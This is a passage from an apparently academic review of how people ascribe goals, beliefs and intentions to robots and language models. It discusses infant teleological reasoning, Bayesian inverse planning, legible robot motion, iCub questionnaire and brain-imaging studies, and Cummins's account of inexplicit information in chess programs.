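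According to Csibra, infants relate what a thing does to its surroundings and the state it ends up in. If they know two of these, they can work out the third. In one experiment, a large ball followed a small one but had to go round a gap that the small one had slipped through. The film never showed it catching up. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still went round, as though they had worked out that it was trying to catch the small one. In another experiment, a ball jumped over a spot hidden behind a screen, and infants looked longer if removing the screen revealed nothing to jump over.

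Despite the title of the 1995 paper, these results do not show that infants ascribe beliefs. Gergely and Csibra later described infants' reasoning as a teleological stance, which explains an action by its actual outcome and the actual surroundings, without mentioning anyone's mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. The teleological answer is that it crossed to get to the other side, and the mentalistic answer is that it wanted to be on the other side. Both predict the same behaviour as long as the chicken is right about the road. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) argues that mentalistic reasoning, which develops later, applies the same principle of efficiency to beliefs and desires.

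The owner of the tea-fetching robot can therefore predict much of what it does without using Dennett's full strategy. To expect it to go round a chair on its way to the cup, she only needs to know where the cup and chair are and assume that it will take an efficient route. To predict what it will do when it is wrong about where the cup is, she needs to ascribe a belief to it.

### From a path to a goal

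Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what somebody does and works back to the goal, which is why they called the model inverse planning. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

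The last term is the prior, which is the probability the observer gave the goal before anything moved. The term before it is the probability that the agent would take this path if it had that goal. That probability comes from a model in which agents usually take the most efficient route but sometimes stray from it, and a single number sets how often they stray.

Suppose there are two cups in the living room, A and B, and the robot has started to move. Its path so far is no detour at all if it is heading for cup A, but it is two steps longer than necessary if it is heading for cup B. Let the probability of a path be proportional to exp(−detour), where the detour is the number of wasted steps. Strictly, one has to divide by a constant for each cup so that the probabilities of all possible paths add up to one. Assume that this constant is the same for both cups, so that it cancels out, and that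 the owner began with no idea which cup the robot would fetch. Then

P(A | path) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88.

Two wasted steps make her fairly confident. If she nearly always drinks from cup B, and so gave A a probability of only 0.2 beforehand, the same path raises that probability to about 0.65. Her confidence also depends on how directly she thinks the robot usually moves. If she knows it wanders, she might count each wasted step as half a step, and with equal priors the probability of A falls to 0.73.

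The model also predicts what the robot will do next. Suppose the robot reaches a gap between two armchairs, where it would turn left nine times in ten if its goal were A and one time in ten if its goal were B. A now has a probability of 0.88 and B has 0.12, so the owner should expect a left turn with a probability of 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.8.

To see whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three letters. They told the volunteers that the dots were intelligent aliens, stopped each animation partway and asked how likely each letter was to be the goal. In some mazes the dot had to go round a solid wall to reach either A or B, so at first people thought A and B about equally likely. In other mazes the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot took exactly the same path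 round this wall, people thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The best version of the model allowed the agent to change its goal now and then, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal, but 0.96 for a much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. The simple rule and the full model give similar answers on most trials, so those trials cannot show which of them people use. Their predictions differ when the latest move fits two possible goals, A and B, equally well but the earlier path favours A. On such trials people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the full model predicts, while the simple rule predicts about equal ratings. In a second experiment, people saw a long stretch of the path and then judged what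 the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The model with changing goals again did best, with a correlation of 0.95, against 0.91 for the simple rule and 0.57 for the fixed goal.

This is good evidence that people can reason this way, although it comes from dots in mazes with labelled goals. The volunteers knew in advance that the dots had goals. The owner makes the same assumption about the robot, since her probabilities for the two cups add up to one and leave no chance that it is after neither. To find out whether the robot has a goal at all, she would have to compare explanations based on goals with mechanical ones, as Orseau and colleagues did.

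The calculation also uses only the robot's behaviour, the layout of the room and the owner's expectations, and nothing about what is inside the robot. The owner would still get 0.88 if the robot were following a magnetic strip that happened to lead to cup A.

### From a path to a belief

In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. Its beliefs therefore always matched the facts, and the observer had to infer only its goal. The researchers also sketched, but did not test there, a more general model in which the agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to perceive. The observer must then infer both a belief and a goal from a single path.

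Suppose a guest moves a cup from the table to a shelf while a robot is facing the wall, and the robot then goes to the bare table. The owner's conclusion about what the robot wants depends on what she thinks it could see. If she assumes that it knows where the cup is, the trip looks like a long detour, and she should conclude that it doesn't want the cup. If she remembers that it was facing the wall, she can still think it wants the cup but mistakenly believes the cup is on the table.

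It is fairly easy to infer what another person knows about her surroundings, because we know roughly what someone with eyes like ours can see from where she is standing. Robots can have quite different senses. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) imagined a busy street with a robot that can detect things behind walls, another that cannot see through glass, and a third that senses what a human would. They suggested that people start from their own point of view and then adjust it for each robot, which takes effort and leaves room for mistakes. This hypothesis is plausible, but they left it for others to test. If a household robot finds cups by a radio tag, it can locate a cup that was moved from the table to a shelf while its back was turned. An owner who reasons from what she could have seen herself will wrongly expect the robot to go to the table.

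### What makes people readier to ascribe a mind

How readily people infer goals and beliefs from a robot's behaviour varies from person to person, and from day to day in the same person. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) proposed an influential explanation of anthropomorphism. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch, in *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, summarize it as three psychological factors: lacking an adequate mental model of the thing, wanting to understand its behaviour, and needing social connection. An owner will be more inclined to see her robot as a person if she doesn't know how it works, if she has to plan her morning around it, or if she lives alone and wants company.

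Dennett recommended the intentional stance under conditions close to the first two, when the design stance is impractical and one needs a prediction. The wish for company, however, may lead a lonely owner to attribute many mental states to her robot without helping her predict what it does.

There may also be an evolutionary reason why people so readily treat robots as agents. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount the psychologist Justin Barrett's argument that humans detect agents too readily because this was once the safer mistake. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator wastes a few moments, but failing to notice a real predator could be fatal.

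The robot's features also matter. Bossema and colleagues list several cues by which people identify agents, including a face with eyes, movement that starts without a push, and responses to what others do. Some of these cues affect people very early in life. In an experiment Csibra describes, babies one to five days old saw two faces, one looking straight at them and the other looking away, and 15 of the 17 babies looked longer at the face looking at them. By twelve months, infants will follow the "gaze" of an object that isn't human if it has responded to their movements and sounds, and ten-month-olds have treated a robot similarly.

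Csibra thinks gaze and response activate a different ability from the one people use to infer goals from paths. A thing's path is evidence of its goal, and its gaze is evidence of what it is attending to. So when a robot turns its camera towards the cup before setting off, its owner gets information that she could not yet get from its path.

A human-like body helps too. Studies reviewed by Bossema and colleagues found that people consider human-like robots more usable and engaging than machine-like ones. But people can also ascribe goals to a robot that lacks such a body, as they did to the triangles. In experiments by Kazunori Terada and colleagues, people ascribed goals to a moving chair and a moving cube more often when these reacted to them than when they moved back and forth at regular intervals. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe mobile litter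 bins that rolled towards rubbish on the floor, then twisted and bowed. Children often picked the rubbish up and dropped it in. The designers concluded that the children had ascribed an intention to the bins, but Schellen and Wykowska point out that a successful interaction is only indirect evidence of this.

People can also become more likely to attribute intentions to a robot when it behaves unpredictably, which is puzzling if they recognize goals by how efficiently it moves toward them. Terada argued that people do not need to ascribe intentions to a machine when its design explains what it does. When it does something unexpected, they may decide that it is broken, but if no fault seems to explain the behaviour, they may see it as intentional. In another of his studies, some people reported feeling deceived when a robot they were playing against made an unexpected move that improved its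 chances of winning.

This fits the comparison between agents and devices. An unexpected act makes the mechanical explanation less probable, and the observer then turns to goals if some goal would account for the act. If a robot has taken the same route every morning for a year and one day takes a longer way around a sleeping dog, its owner will probably think it wanted to avoid the dog. If it spins on the spot, she will probably think it is faulty, because no obvious goal would explain the spinning.

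Bossema and colleagues tested how surprising behaviour and movement style together affect the intentions people ascribe to a robot. They showed 108 people videos of a robotic arm inside a flexible tube, which made it look like a pillar without a head or face. In some videos it moved in straight lines at a steady speed, and in others it moved in curves at varying speeds. People ascribed more intentions to the robot when it moved in the curved, expressive style, but only when it was also doing something surprising. Expressive movement may therefore not lead people to ascribe intentions to a robot whose behaviour they already find easy to explain.

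### Movement that is easy to read

If people infer goals from paths, a designer can choose a path that makes the inference easier. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in 2013 that legibility and predictability are different and sometimes conflict. According to Bossema and colleagues, Dragan's team had people watch videos of three agents, which differed in complexity and in how human they looked, reaching for objects.

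In the terms of inverse planning, predictable motion has a high P(path | goal), and legible motion has a high P(goal | path). Suppose that cups A and B stand close together on the table and the robot rolls straight towards them. This is the efficient route to either cup, so the path is no detour for A and none for B, and the owner's estimate stays at 0.5 until the last moment. Now suppose that the robot swings out early to A's side. This wastes half a step if it wants A, but two and a half steps if it wants B. On the same assumptions as before, the probability of A is

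exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + exp(−2.5)) ≈ 0.88.

A robot fetching one of two cups takes a slightly worse route than the straight one. If its owner had known which cup it was going to fetch, she would have thought this route only about 60 per cent as probable as the straight one. But the route lets her know the robot's goal much sooner, so she can pick up the other cup without colliding with it.

A designer who adds a curve to a robot's movement to show observers that it is going to fetch cup A is doing what Heider and Simmel did when they moved cardboard shapes so that they seemed to chase each other. This isn't dishonest if the robot really is going to fetch cup A, and the owner is safer for knowing. But a designer could add the same curve to the movement of a machine that cannot tell one cup from another. When designers shape a robot's movements to look purposeful, those movements become weaker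 evidence that anything inside the robot is guiding it towards a goal.

### Folk psychology, theory of mind and anthropomorphism

Researchers often use these terms as synonyms for the intentional stance. Thellman and Ziemke tried to distinguish them, drawing on work by the psychologists Richard Griffin and Simon Baron-Cohen.

Folk psychology is everything ordinary people think about minds. It includes generalizations such as "tired people are irritable", opinions about pain, moods and character, and the common belief that robots have no minds. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to explain a particular individual's behaviour by that individual's mental states. Taking the intentional stance means using such states to predict behaviour. A robot's owner may hold the folk-psychological belief that machines don't think, and still take the intentional stance when she steps aside because the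 robot "wants" to get past.

Schellen and Wykowska explain that anthropomorphism is broader than the intentional stance because it covers human traits of every kind. An owner who names her robot and thinks of it as shy is anthropomorphizing it, even if she never uses its shyness to predict what it will do.

Thellman and Ziemke also thought that researchers had confused several questions about robots: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps predict what the robots will do. People watching a cartoon know that Donald Duck has no mental states, but they easily see that he is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. Similarly, someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms but deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind.

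They treated all of these questions as independent. This lets psychologists study attribution without first settling what a mind is. Dennett would object to part of it, because he thinks evidence of how well these ascriptions predict a robot's behaviour is also evidence of whether it has beliefs. In 2019 Thellman and Ziemke found plenty of evidence that people ascribe mental states to robots, but very little on whether doing so improves their predictions. They recommended testing this with cases like the moved cup, where an observer who ignores the robot's false belief will predict its behaviour incorrectly.

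### What fluent language adds

Many robots now talk, and fluent speech invites people to ascribe more than goals to them. Freire and colleagues coined the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind language that resembles human conversation, much as people see faces in clouds. They think the impression can persist even when the user knows she is talking to a computer.

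In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that people treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind because, for most of human history, almost everything that could hold an open-ended conversation was a person. The inference was reasonable then, since fluent conversation is evidence of a person only to the extent that other things rarely produce it. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, can now produce it too, so the inference is much less reliable than it was, but people still make it.

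In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that replied to users by matching simple patterns in what they typed. Some users mistakenly credited it with understanding and empathy. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that language models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a consistent performance would not show that users are right about them and might only strengthen the illusion.

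Neither *LLMorphism* nor the review by Freire and colleagues contains new experiments, although Capraro cites studies from 2024 to 2026 in which users ascribed mental states to language models, including some related to experience. The argument in both papers is about chatbots, but it applies at least as strongly to a household robot that talks, moves and looks at things.

Speech gives the robot's owner evidence that she could not get from its path. If it announces that it will fetch the blue cup, she can infer its goal before it moves. If it says the cup is on the table when it isn't, she can infer its false belief before it rolls to the wrong place. We can usually rely on such remarks from a person because what people say and do normally depends on the same beliefs and intentions. In a robot, one program may produce the sentences while another steers the wheels, and the owner cannot tell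 from the fluency of the sentences how closely the two are connected. She can check an announcement about the blue cup by watching where the robot goes. If it adds that it was worried she might be thirsty, she has nothing comparable to check, because it would take the same route whether or not it had been worried.

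## Experiments on whether people take the intentional stance toward robots

Heider and Simmel's students told stories about the triangles, but nobody had offered them a mechanical alternative. A mechanical description is always available for a robot, because everyone knows that somebody built it. Researchers have therefore tested whether people take the intentional stance toward robots by offering them both mechanical and intentional descriptions and recording which they prefer.

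### The iCub questionnaire

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, built a questionnaire of 34 stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. In one story, iCub is playing cards with a man. The man looks away, and iCub leans towards his cards and then returns to its place. Below the photographs are two sentences, one saying that iCub was trying to cheat and the other that it was unbalanced for a moment. People move a slider from the midpoint towards the sentence they find more plausible, which gives a score from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

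The 106 people who took the test online were Italian speakers, and 89 of them were completely unfamiliar with robots. Their average score was 40.73. Marchesi and colleagues compared this with 0, found a very clear difference, and concluded that people sometimes choose mentalistic explanations. That is true, but 0 is an easy score to exceed, since the average could only be 0 if everybody moved the slider fully to the mechanistic end in every story.

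Comparing the average with 50, the midpoint of the scale, is more informative. The published figures imply that individual averages had a standard deviation of about 14.6, so roughly two-thirds of people averaged between 26 and 55. With 106 people, the group's average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and it is more than six standard errors below 50. People therefore leaned towards the mechanical description, but not very far. Of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it.

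The averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78, and nine of the 34 were above 50. One story averaged 50.28, with a standard deviation of about 42. The standard deviation would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly along the scale, and 50 if half had been at each end, so most people had evidently chosen one description or the other rather than being undecided. Since few people had an average near 0 or 100 across the stories, they must also have changed their preference from story to story. Dennett thought that people could switch stances as it suited them, and these answers fit his view better than a division of the public into those who see minds in robots and those who don't.

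It is hard to tell whether 41 is a high score, because there is nothing to compare it with. The researchers tried putting a human in iCub's place, but people found the task very strange, since nobody normally explains human behaviour by the calibration of motors. An earlier study by Sam Thellman and colleagues, which Marchesi and colleagues describe, avoided this problem. It showed people pictures and descriptions of a person or a humanoid robot doing something, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning it, and asked how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible various explanations were. The ratings were very similar for the person and the robot, although people were less confident about the robot. People thus seem willing to explain a robot's behaviour much as they would a person's, but many prefer a mechanical explanation when offered one.

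### Robots among people

*The Intentional Stance Test-2* reports a revision of the questionnaire. The researchers gave the original stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together statistically. These fell into two groups of six. According to the paper, iCub interacts with people in one group and is alone in the other. Scores averaged 51 for the stories with people and 31 for the others. In a second sample of 135 people, the averages were 49 and 28.

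Marchesi and colleagues looked for such a difference in 2019 and reported none. However, they tested whether people who gave high scores to one story with humans in it also gave high scores to the others, which can be false even if stories with humans score higher on average. The scores they published for each story average about 50 for the 13 stories that show people and about 35 for the other 21, so the difference appears in all three samples.

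The explanation offered in 2021 is that an interaction is more complex than a solitary action, so people simplify it by thinking about intentions. Watching an interaction may also engage the abilities people use to understand one another. But the mentalistic sentences also explain more in the stories with people. In one story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. People choose between saying that iCub understood that she wanted the ball and that it tracked the movement of her hand. Only the first sentence explains why iCub gave her the ball. Some of the difference between the two groups of stories may therefore come from how well the sentences fit the pictures.

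The introduction to the 2021 paper predicts that people who enjoy hard thinking will be less inclined to take the intentional stance, because they will make the effort to find a more accurate, mechanical explanation. Instead, they were slightly more inclined to take it, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two groups of stories. The discussion nevertheless presents this as what the theory predicts. The correlations are small, but they don't support the idea that people ascribe mental states to robots out of mental laziness.

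Test scores also reflect people's views of iCub more than their views of robots in general. People with higher scores tended to rate iCub as having more agency, with correlations of about 0.4. When people in the second sample rated another humanoid robot, NAO or Pepper, the correlation was 0.22 for the stories with people and 0.08 for the stories without, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

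### Repetition and company

In *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*, Abubshait and Wykowska (2020) had people watch a real iCub move, rather than only answer a questionnaire about photographs. Each person sat facing the robot, which was between two screens. On each trial, the robot opened its eyes, looked at the person and then turned to one of the screens. Half a second later, a letter appeared on that screen or the other, equally often, and the person pressed a key to identify it. One group completed 96 trials, another 176 and a third 256. Everyone answered half of the iCub questionnaire before the trials and the other half afterwards.

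On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score rose by 0.57 in the group with the fewest trials, by 0.58 in the middle group and by only 0.08 in the group with the most. Abubshait and Wykowska concluded that a short encounter makes people more likely to attribute intentions to a robot, and that this effect fades as the robot repeats itself. The result is suggestive at best, because they had planned to test 63 people but the pandemic stopped them and they could analyse only 26. With about nine people in a group, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance. All three groups also saw the same repetitive behaviour, in different amounts, so the experiment cannot show what effect variable behaviour would have had.

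People respond faster when a letter appears where someone else is looking, and the experiment also measured this effect. It grew from about 8 milliseconds in the group with the fewest trials to about 15 in the group with the most. If both patterns hold up in larger samples, people can follow a robot's gaze more strongly without becoming more inclined to ascribe intentions to it. Gaze-following would then be a poor measure of the intentional stance.

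Terada's comparison of a reactive chair with one that moved at regular intervals comes closer to testing variable behaviour. However, his team measured the stance by describing Dennett's three stances to people and asking which one they had taken. Schellen and Wykowska object that this method requires people to have some grasp of Dennett's terms and to report their own thinking accurately, and that such reports are notoriously unreliable.

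Abubshait, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance*, argue that people take the stance more readily when an interaction creates a bond with the robot, because they may then feel that it is like them. They report that people who believed they were sharing an experience with the robot, with or without a common goal, were more likely to take the intentional stance than people in less interactive experiments.

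If Abubshait and colleagues are right, a feeling of companionship can lead people to ascribe goals to a robot, as well as the reverse. In that case, an owner who has come to see her robot as a companion cannot use her readiness to ascribe goals to it as independent evidence that it is one.

### Playing against a robot in a brain scanner

Researchers can use brain scans to measure people's reactions to a robot without asking them to choose a description. According to Datteri's *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026), in 2012 Thierry Chaminade and his colleagues scanned people's brains during games of rock, paper, scissors. The researchers told the players that their opponent was a human, a small humanoid robot with artificial intelligence and a strategy for winning, or a machine that chose at random.

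The medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, which researchers associate with thinking about other minds, responded only to the human opponent. Some other areas responded more strongly to the robot than to the random machine, and most strongly to the human. Chaminade's team concluded that playing against an artificial intelligence did not engage the brain areas involved in taking the intentional stance.

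The choice of game weakens this conclusion. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors against a perfect opponent is to choose at random, so assuming that an opponent is rational does not help a player predict its next move. Someone who would take the intentional stance toward a chess computer might not take it in this game. A player could also reason about a robot's strategy without using the brain areas she uses to think about a person.

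Other studies differ on how strongly these areas respond to machines. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) cites earlier evidence that activity associated with thinking about minds increases with a robot's human likeness. Schellen and Wykowska describe an experiment by Ceylan Özdem and her colleagues in which all participants interacted with the same robotic avatar. The areas involved in thinking about minds were more active in those who believed a person was controlling the avatar than in those who believed it was following a program.

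The avatar was the same for everyone, so its appearance cannot explain this difference. But a person who believes that a human is controlling an avatar is, unsurprisingly, thinking about the human. Many studies change people's beliefs in a similar way. For example, Sören Krach and his colleagues first let people meet several kinds of agent and then led them to believe that they were interacting with a particular one. Datteri points out that such instructions make people more or less likely to take the intentional stance, but that experimenters have often not checked whether people took it.

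### Irony from an artificial companion

A robot that talks gives people a further reason to ascribe intentions to it. Rao and colleagues studied this with text alone, using irony as their test. For example, someone says she has eaten fried chicken all day, and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" Readers will take the reply as irony if they think the replier knows better, but as a mistake if they doubt that the replier understood the first remark.

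They asked 59 Mandarin speakers to read short exchanges of this kind, telling 30 that both speakers were human and the other 29 that the replies came from an AI companion. In fact the researchers had prepared all the replies, which were the same for both groups. The participants each read 40 replies that made sense only as irony and 40 that were literally appropriate, such as the same compliment to someone who had been eating salad. Afterwards, they went through the exchanges again and explained each reply that did not fit.

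Rao and colleagues had set out three possible outcomes. People who took the full intentional stance toward the AI would recognize its irony as often as a human's, people who took a partial stance would recognize it less often, and people who took no such stance would mostly see mistakes. The results matched the second outcome. Participants saw irony in about 55 per cent of the AI's ironic replies and about 70 per cent of the human's. They put 634 of the AI's replies down to irony and 455 to misunderstanding, compared with 842 and 177 for the human speaker.

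The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people read the decisive word ("healthily" in the example). Ironic words usually produce a more positive voltage than literal ones, starting about half a second after they appear. Psychologists associate this response, called the P600, with rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one. Irony raised the voltage by 0.62 microvolts when people thought the speaker was human and by 0.35 when they thought it was an AI. An earlier response, about a fifth of a second after the word appeared, was also weaker for the AI.

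Rao and colleagues took the weaker P600 to mean that people ascribed less intention to the AI. Within the AI group, however, the response was also weaker in people who considered AI more sincere and trustworthy, which the researchers interpreted as those people understanding the irony with less effort. Both readings may be right, so a weaker response alone does not show whether someone ascribed less intention or found the intention easier to see. The answers people gave afterwards are better evidence of a partial stance.

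Even those answers measure something narrower than the intentional stance. Saying that a speaker misunderstood a remark ascribes a false belief to the speaker, and ascribing false beliefs is also part of taking the intentional stance. Participants who chose "misunderstanding" may have regarded the AI as having beliefs and goals but being poor at conversation. The study shows that people are less ready to attribute irony to an AI than to a human, but it doesn't show that they are treating the AI as a mere mechanism when they decline to do so.

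### The missing assumption of rationality

All these experiments leave out part of what Dennett meant. In a 2022 review, Thellman, Maartje de Graaf and Tom Ziemke found that researchers used a wide range of terms, including "mind perception", "theory of mind" and "intentional stance". According to Datteri's *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), the three reviewers thought these terms all referred to the same phenomenon and recommended calling it the attribution of mental states. In his 2026 paper, Datteri argues that the experiments do study this, but that it is only half of the intentional stance. The other half is the assumption that the robot will act rationally on its beliefs and desires.

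His argument is that each half can occur without the other. Someone can expect a robot to behave in the best way for its purpose without ascribing any mental states to it. Datteri's model for this is the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", which has four steps:

1. Specify the system's goal, which need not be a desire. A thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room warm without wanting anything.
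2. Describe the environment, including only those features that are accessible to the system.
3. Make some minimal assumptions about the limits on its computing power.
4. Work out the best behaviour under these conditions, and expect that.

People can also ascribe mental states without assuming rationality. Suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery is low, and two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is most rational, and so to go to the kitchen. The second uses a rule that whenever this machine wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. They make the same prediction. But the second observer may also have other rules, such as one that the machine turns in a full circle and stops under certain conditions. Under those conditions their predictions differ,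 although both ascribe the same belief and desire.

Datteri suggests calling the second approach a mentalistic design stance. He thinks ordinary people may well take it toward robots, because they know robots are designed but also suppose they store information and goals. Nobody can tell from the iCub questionnaire whether people do this. A person who prefers the sentence about cheating may expect iCub to cheat whenever cheating would help it, or may think it has a fixed habit of looking at cards.

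Datteri also doubts that the mechanistic sentences avoid ascribing mental states. A robot that tracks a girl's hand presumably has some internal representation of where the hand is, so saying that it tracks the hand comes close to ascribing a mental state to it. A pretest by Marchesi and colleagues gives him some support. They asked 14 people with philosophy degrees to rate the sentences, without pictures or any mention of a robot, from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, close to the midpoint. The researchers then rewrote 15 pairs, but Datteri's objection still applies to the "tracked" sentence in the final questionnaire.

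His criticism is stronger for prediction than for explanation. Someone who explains that iCub leaned over because it wanted to see the man's cards is already treating the movement as a sensible way of getting what it wanted. Almost any explanation of this kind assumes some rationality. But explaining one past movement doesn't commit her to any view of what iCub will do in the next hand, and participants aren't asked for such a prediction in any of the 34 stories.

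### Whether people mean it

In his 2024 paper, Datteri argues that Thellman and Ziemke's distinction between ascribing mental states to a robot and thinking that those states are real is harder to draw than it seems. He asks what must be true for someone, John, to attribute a belief to a robot. Saying so or ticking a sentence in a questionnaire is neither necessary nor sufficient, because John can attribute a belief while standing still and silent, and he can say that the robot believes it is raining without meaning it literally. Datteri concludes that attributing a mental state to a robot consists in believing that the robot has it. By this definition, John cannot attribute a belief to the robot and remain neutral about whether the belief is real, though he can speak as if the robot had one.

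Dennett's chess player predicts the computer's next move from its goals and does not care whether it really has any. Under Datteri's definition, the player accepts the goals for the sake of prediction but does not attribute them to the computer. Many readers will find it more natural to say that the player does attribute goals to the computer but leaves open whether they are real. On either usage, Datteri's point about questionnaires holds, because what people say or choose does not reveal what they believe.

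Four people could prefer the sentence about cheating and all move the slider to 80, but for different reasons. One may think that iCub literally wanted to see the cards. Another may think that it wanted to see them only within a story, as Donald Duck wants his popcorn back. A third may think that the sentence is true because of something in iCub's program that isn't mental. A fourth may have no opinion about robot minds but find the sentence useful.

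Whether people believe that a robot's mental states are real may make little difference to how well they predict its behaviour, and Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that it does. The belief matters more when the question is whether to treat the robot as a partner. The questionnaire would give the same score to an owner who thinks her robot's wish to bring the tea is only a convenient way of speaking and to one who thinks the wish is real. Yet the first owner can disregard the wish whenever it is inconvenient, while the second may feel that she owes it some consideration.

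### A better test

A better test would ask people to predict what a robot will do in situations where different ways of thinking about it lead to different predictions. Datteri proposes adapting Gergely and colleagues' jumping-ball experiment, which defined rationality narrowly but precisely as taking the shortest path that avoids obstacles. Researchers need a definition like this because Dennett declined to say exactly what he meant by rationality.

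For example, suppose participants have repeatedly watched the household robot go round an armchair to fetch a cup from the table. Somebody then takes the armchair away while the robot is looking, and afterwards moves the cup to a shelf while the robot is facing the wall. The experimenter asks the participants where the robot will go and by what route.

Someone who takes the intentional stance should expect the robot to go straight across the cleared floor to the table, because it has seen that the way is clear but not that the cup has moved. Someone who expects efficient behaviour but ignores the robot's beliefs should expect it to go straight to the shelf. Someone who expects a fixed routine should expect it to go round the place where the armchair used to be. These answers would show how people predict the robot's behaviour, whatever words they use to describe it. One trial would not be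 enough, since a person might also think the robot has a second camera or a poor memory, but a series of trials could separate these possibilities.

Researchers could then let the robot move and check whose predictions were right. The iCub questionnaire has no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the intentional stance helps anybody predict what a robot will do. According to Datteri, few studies have dealt with this kind of prediction, and one of them is Thellman and Ziemke's 2020 study of how people keep track of what robots perceive.

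Researchers need a separate measure of whether people think the robot's beliefs are real. They could ask participants whether the robot literally believed that the cup was on the table, whether this was only a useful way of speaking, or whether they had no view. The answers would be self-reports, with the usual weaknesses, and Schellen and Wykowska hope for less direct measures, such as the speed and accuracy of people's responses. Even so, researchers could compare the answers with the participants' predictions to find out whether people who predict a robot's behaviour equally well from its goals also agree about whether it has goals.

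## What robots represent inside, and how it differs from what users attribute

A designer of chess programs once complained to Dennett about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Dennett pointed out that the program used explicit representations, but none of them resembled the sentence "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from the way the program's parts worked together.

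Questionnaires can measure what people attribute to a robot, but not whether anything inside the robot corresponds to it. Nothing inside the chess program seems to correspond to the attribution, although the attribution predicts its play quite well. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the designer's remark false. The more practical question of what the program was doing has several possible answers.

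### Inexplicit information

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, noted that a chess program may generate the goal of deploying its queen early while it runs, even if its code doesn't mention that goal. For example, an instruction might tell the program to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise in the opening, the program will regularly generate the goal of deploying its queen, and somebody inspecting the computer's memory during a game would find it there. To keep the case interesting, Cummins assumed that no such goal appears in memory either.

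He used the term "inexplicit information" for information that a system has but that no symbol in it represents. It can come from the order in which a program does things. For example, a program that finds faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if it kept no record of this, because otherwise it would not have reached that step.

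A chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason, even if it follows a rule that seems to keep the queen at home. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. Suppose also that the programmer designed the scoring of moves for the middle and end of the game, when aggression is useful. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the other pieces' moves score badly and the program turns to its queen much too soon.

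Inexplicit information can also depend on the surroundings. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house by telling her where to turn and which parked car to look for. These directions carry information about where he lives, and if they led her to the bus depot, she could fairly complain that he had misinformed her. But she could not work out the location from the directions alone. If she also had directions to another man's house, she could not tell whether the two men lived in the same place without following both sets on the ground or on a detailed map.

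A chess program may bring its queen out early in game after game because of how its opponents play. Perhaps its tactics for controlling the centre of the board are poor, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarked that in this case the goal of bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's.

Finally, the programmer may have written an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins denied that even this program believes it should. It executes the instruction much as a rubber band "executes" the rule to stretch when pulled. The instruction may be in a file on the computer's disk, but the chess program doesn't read that file. A separate program, the interpreter, reads it to run the chess program.

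Cummins thought that something counts as a system's knowledge or belief only if the system represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning and can revise it in the light of evidence. The chess program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting these conditions, and fully meets them if the program can learn, but its preference for bringing its queen out early does not meet them.

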